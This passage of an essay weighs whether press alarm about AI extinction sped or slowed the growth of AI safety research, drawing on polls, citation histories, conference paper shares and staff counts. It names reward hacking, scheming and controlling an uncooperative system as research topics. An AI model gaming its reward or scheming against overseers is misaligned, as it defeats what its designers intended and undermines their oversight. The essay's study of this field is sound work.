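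This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of concern, so worrying more about one risk means worrying less about another. In an October 2026 poll consistent with this evidence, about eight in ten American adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

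But Hoes and Gilardi measured what people felt after reading a few headlines. Members of the public can worry about two things at once, whereas a grantmaker cannot spend the same dollar on both, and a parliament has limited time for debate. The critics are mostly concerned with money and legislation, so the experiment does not answer their complaint. The complaint probably also lost AI safety some goodwill among ethics researchers, who would otherwise have been natural allies on issues like opaque systems and human oversight.

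### Lasting damage or delay

News coverage is still alarming. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* carried a Reuters story about video statements by current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and employees insisted that their fears were sincere and not marketing. According to the caption under the main photograph, however, the real danger "isn't a robot apocalypse" but biased data, so the article also included the criticism that extinction warnings are a distraction.

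The people giving these warnings build the systems themselves. Before most of them spoke up, researchers' support for safety work had already risen by 20 percentage points, while editors were still using pictures from the *Terminator*. Support should not have risen if sensational coverage had permanently discredited the subject. The rise fits the AI-winter explanation much better, because researchers became more willing to discuss powerful AI as they saw more of it.

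Delay is much harder to rule out. Better AI was increasing support for safety research while the coverage may have been slowing that increase, but a survey shows only the combined result. Suppose that with sober coverage, support would have reached 69% in 2019 instead of 2022. AI Impacts would still have recorded the same figures in 2016 and 2022, so its surveys would not have revealed the three-year delay. The field was so small then that losing even ten good researchers for three years would have been serious.

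The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference banned reporters, acting as if sensational coverage could hurt credibility among AI researchers. They knew the researchers they were inviting, so their judgement is probably better evidence about 2015 than a survey taken years later. But the meeting had many other advantages, so its success doesn't show how much banning reporters helped.

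## What citation and publication counts can show

AI Impacts asked no comparable questions between 2016 and 2022, so its surveys are too far apart to show what any one event did. Researchers publish papers every year, and databases go back well before the first Summit. Counts of papers and citations could therefore, in principle, show whether the warnings of 2014 or the Puerto Rico conference changed what researchers worked on.

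### How the test works

A citation history counts the works that cite a text each year, and a publication history counts the papers published on a subject each year. To look for an event's effect, a researcher would calculate safety papers as a share of all AI papers for each year, then extend the trend from before the event. If the later shares are clearly above the extended trend, something changed at about that time.

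Dividing the number of safety papers by the number of all AI papers matters because AI research as a whole has grown so fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety papers rise from 100 to 400 a year while all AI papers rise from 10,000 to 40,000. Safety papers have quadrupled, but their share of the total is still 1%.

A comparison of the years before and after a conference also has to account for the earlier trend. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the share was 1.0%, 1.2% and 1.4% in the three years before a conference and 1.6%, 1.8% and 2.0% in the three years after. The share rose by 0.2 points a year both before and after, so these figures are no evidence that the conference had any effect, even though the three-year average went up by half.

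*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that publications accelerated after 2015 in every subfield it compares, probably because of deep learning and larger datasets. Citation growth picked up after 2013 and became much stronger after 2015. Almost any AI text circulating at the time would therefore have seemed to be quickly gaining attention. A good test would compare growth in safety research with growth in a subfield that nobody was warning the public about.

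### Four founding works

The best texts for a citation history are those published before the publicity began. Two examples from 2008 are Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in a book about global catastrophic risks, which Bostrom co-edited, and Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", an early argument for the idea now called instrumental convergence. Neither text changed between 2008 and 2015, so a sudden rise in its citations would have to come from something outside it. *Superintelligence* (2014) and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) are less useful because they have no citation history from before the publicity.

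OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works, has ready-made yearly citation counts for only the last ten years, so at the end of 2026 they start in about 2017. For the two 2008 works, the counts leave out all the years before the warnings and the Puerto Rico conference, and the first two years after. They also leave out the first years after *Superintelligence* was published. To run the test, someone would have to list every work that cites the 2008 texts and sort them by date.

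The choice of database also affects who appears to be citing a work. In February 2025 PhilArchive, a philosophy archive, listed 35 citations of Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), or about two a year. The top three works on the list were David Chalmers's 2010 paper on the Singularity and two articles from journals on the ethics of technology. This is consistent with philosophers taking up the early work before machine-learning researchers did, but a philosophy archive would give that impression anyway. Chalmers also spoke at a Summit in New York, so outreach may have contributed to at least one of the 35 citations.

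Machine-learning researchers have a more natural text to cite. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credit "Concrete Problems" with turning their concerns into a technical agenda. It set out five problems:

- unwanted side effects
- reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted
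- supervising systems whose work is hard for people to check
- exploring safely while learning
- coping with situations unlike those in training

Someone who works on reward hacking can cite this paper without having heard of the 2008 chapter. Citation counts would then understate the early works' influence, since some of it reached researchers through a later paper.

"Concrete Problems" had six authors, four of whom had already had some contact with the people and events in this history. Chris Olah spoke at the 2012 Summit, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt received grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and Dario Amodei joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011. These contacts don't prove that outreach led to the paper, and no citation count could settle the question. If outreach did lead to it, a few conversations may have influenced the literature more than years of press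 coverage.

### What counts as a safety paper

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) published the first broad count in *AI safety*. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They found a significant increase in research since 2015, which that year's conference and grants might seem to explain.

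However, Juric and colleagues plotted the number of papers rather than their share of AI research, so their result has the same problem as the first invented example. They also searched for much more than the paperclip problem. Interpretability, or making a model's decisions understandable, contributed most to the growth. The most common journal for the technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and more than 900 papers listed fuzzy systems, an older AI technique, as a keyword. Reward hacking and interruptibility, the ability to switch a system off, are closer to the founders' concerns but received much less attention. There was hardly any work on AI policy until 2018, four years after Musk and Hawking spoke.

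Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) were more selective in *AI Safety for Everyone*, keeping 383 of 2,783 papers. The papers they kept had to include making AI safe in their stated motivation and use methods that applied beyond a single industry. They saw increasing growth since 2016 and assumed deep learning was partly responsible. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data. Undesirable behaviour was the least common of their eight types of risk, and their examples were machines that rewrite their own code and machines that accept correction.

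Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use this to argue against treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk, because they think that view could exclude researchers who come to safety for other reasons. The review shows that there are many such researchers. It cannot show whether talk of extinction discouraged any of them, since it includes only people who published on safety.

Other counts define AI safety research differently. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* covered only robustness, interpretability and reward learning. It left out "distributional shift" as a search term, apparently because it was too broad, whereas Juric and colleagues included the subject. Riedel and Deibel, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, listed work motivated by the safety of transformative AI, partly to help donors assess organisations. Selecting papers by motive suits a study of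 recruitment better, but motive is hard to judge from an abstract, and authors who want a grant or a publication may have reason to adjust the motive they state.

A later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The similar totals result from how the papers were collected and don't show the relative size of the two fields. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, while the safety papers are the 383 from the earlier review plus 1,397 collected mainly from 35 laboratories and other groups, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. A sample that starts from known safety organisations is useful for describing their work, but it is a poor measure of how many outsiders joined the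 field.

### Safety's share of AI research

Under a very broad definition, the number of AI safety articles has grown quickly, but their share of AI research has not clearly risen. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety-related articles appeared between 2018 and 2023 and that the yearly number grew by 312%. They still made up only about 2% of AI research. The observatory's previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, also put the share at 2%. This is very like the first invented example, although rounding could hide a real change, since 1.5% and 2.4% would both be published as 2%.

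A narrower definition of AI safety gives very different results. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. A language model was used to classify the papers by title and abstract, separating work on misalignment and the most advanced systems from work on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability.

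| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold while the conferences grew about 4.4-fold, so safety's share of papers rose about 25-fold. That multiple depends heavily on 2019, when there were only nine safety papers. If the language model missed another nine that year, the share rose only about 12-fold.

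Silva and Oduro found nearly the same pattern at ten conferences, where safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence because both teams used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and gave them similar definitions. Silva and Oduro also tried a model from a different family on a sample, and it agreed with the first model in 85% of cases on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper, but chance would have produced much of that agreement.

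The table starts too late to measure the immediate effects of the events of 2014 and 2015. Still, nine papers out of 2,701 is very few for 2019, more than four years after the Puerto Rico conference. If the celebrity warnings had quickly drawn many machine-learning researchers into work on advanced AI, there should have been more. FLI's grantees had published dozens of papers by then, but many probably appeared elsewhere or would count as ordinary reliability research under the narrower definition.

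The share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. Papers take months to write and review, so much of the work published in 2024 must have started in 2023. Yudkowsky's essay in TIME and the statement on extinction both appeared that year, which was also ChatGPT's first full year. Alarm may have led some researchers to work on safety, but they also suddenly had capable language models to study, and companies wanted those models to behave well.

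The subjects these researchers chose suggest that the models drew them in more than the alarm did. According to Silva and Oduro, 72% of safety papers were about interpretability, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 of 2,182 were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or controlling an uncooperative system, which are the topics someone frightened by the extinction statement would probably choose. In the LessWrong post, which includes 2026, 101 of 2,328 papers fall into the same four categories, a larger but still small share. This evidence is only suggestive, because a person can study how models work out of fear of what later ones might do.

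### Who is behind the papers

Acknowledgements can link funding to research more directly than citations can, since authors name their funders. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the full texts of papers for a list of safety organisations and funders. It found that 120 papers credited Open Philanthropy, 10 credited the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker from effective altruism, and 8 credited FLI. FLI's low figure is a poor measure of its 2015 competition, because many of the projects it funded ran for three years and the count begins in 2019.

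In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available texts did, or about 16%. Papers with no such link rose from 4 to 804 and account for roughly 85% of the growth. The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change these results much. The established community has grown, but most of the recent papers come from people outside it, whom Open Philanthropy's surveys would have been unlikely to reach.

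Researchers may have entered AI safety through a supervisor, an employer or an interest in language models. A headline may have influenced a few of them, but acknowledgements and citations would not record that.

Citations at least suggest that other researchers find the work useful. The average safety article in ETO's latest data has 28 citations, against 16 for AI articles in general. But ETO defines safety so broadly that the figure is weak evidence of how researchers regard the founders' worry, and a few famous papers can raise an average. In the earlier edition, the averages were 33 for safety and 16 for AI. The safety average may have fallen only because the articles are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations.

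### How many people work in the field

Head counts avoid some of these problems because they include salaried staff who don't publish. Known organisations had the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff in 2022, 300 of them technical, and about 1,100 in 2025, 600 of them technical. A curve fitted to the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year, doubling about every three and a half years.

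The early part of that curve is much less reliable than the end, because it appears to give each organisation the same number of staff in every year since its founding. DeepMind, for example, has 30 technical safety workers on the list, so the method would give it 30 in 2010, when it was looking for its first investors. The same method would put the whole field at about 50 technical workers in 2010 and 110 in 2017, whereas *Building the field of AI safety* put the 2017 total at a few dozen. If the lower figure is right, the curve starts too high and understates how fast the field has grown.

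Even the recent numbers depend on who is counted. The list has 10 people at Russell's centre at Berkeley, but a member of the centre put the number at about 18. It has 25 at a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. It also leaves out many academics who study safety but don't belong to a safety organisation, and they seem to be writing most of the papers.

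### Separating publicity from everything else

Even with a perfect count, it would be hard to tell what caused a rise in safety papers around 2015. *Superintelligence*, the celebrity warnings, Tim Urban's essay, the Puerto Rico conference and FLI's grants all came within about a year, deep learning was improving throughout, and yearly figures give only two data points for the period. Any of these causes, or several together, could have led to a 2016 paper, so a sudden jump in safety's share would fit every explanation. Comparing safety with another subfield would account for the general growth of AI, but it would not separate the effects of the book, the money and the headlines.

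Juric and colleagues warn that a considerable amount of interesting work never reaches peer-reviewed outlets, and that some of it appears only in blog posts and the comments below them. Databases therefore show very little for the years when Yudkowsky was writing the Sequences. MIRI later chose to keep most of its research private. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a community produces 50 pieces of research a year and publishes 5 in journals. If it later publishes 25 in journals, a database will show a fivefold increase even though the amount of research has not changed. Some of the growth after 2015 probably came from this kind of shift, as people who had written for LessWrong began to write for conferences.

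Attention can also be hostile. In December 2018 a blogger for Responsible Intelligent Systems, a university research project on responsible AI, read a Vox article about the dangers of AI, thought it well written but misguided, and followed it to Omohundro's paper from ten years earlier. The blogger then wrote *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018). The press coverage had led an academic reader to the original argument, as defenders of such coverage hope it will, but the reader was not persuaded. If the post had been a journal article, it would have raised Omohundro's citation count as much as a favourable paper would. Roytburg and Miller chose to study who writes papers together partly because citations are an imperfect sign of how people receive an idea.

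Co-authorship is stronger evidence that someone has joined a field, since it takes months of work. Among researchers with at least two papers on safety or ethics, Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were within the same camp. This shows which camp people ended up in but not what brought them there, which could have been a friend, a grant or a film.

The effect of money would be easier to isolate. About half of the finalists in FLI's 2015 competition won grants, so researchers could compare the winners' later papers with those of the finalists who narrowly lost. Both groups had similar interests and had passed the same first round, so most of the difference between them would come from the grant. This comparison could not measure the effect of publicity, because both groups had seen the same press coverage.
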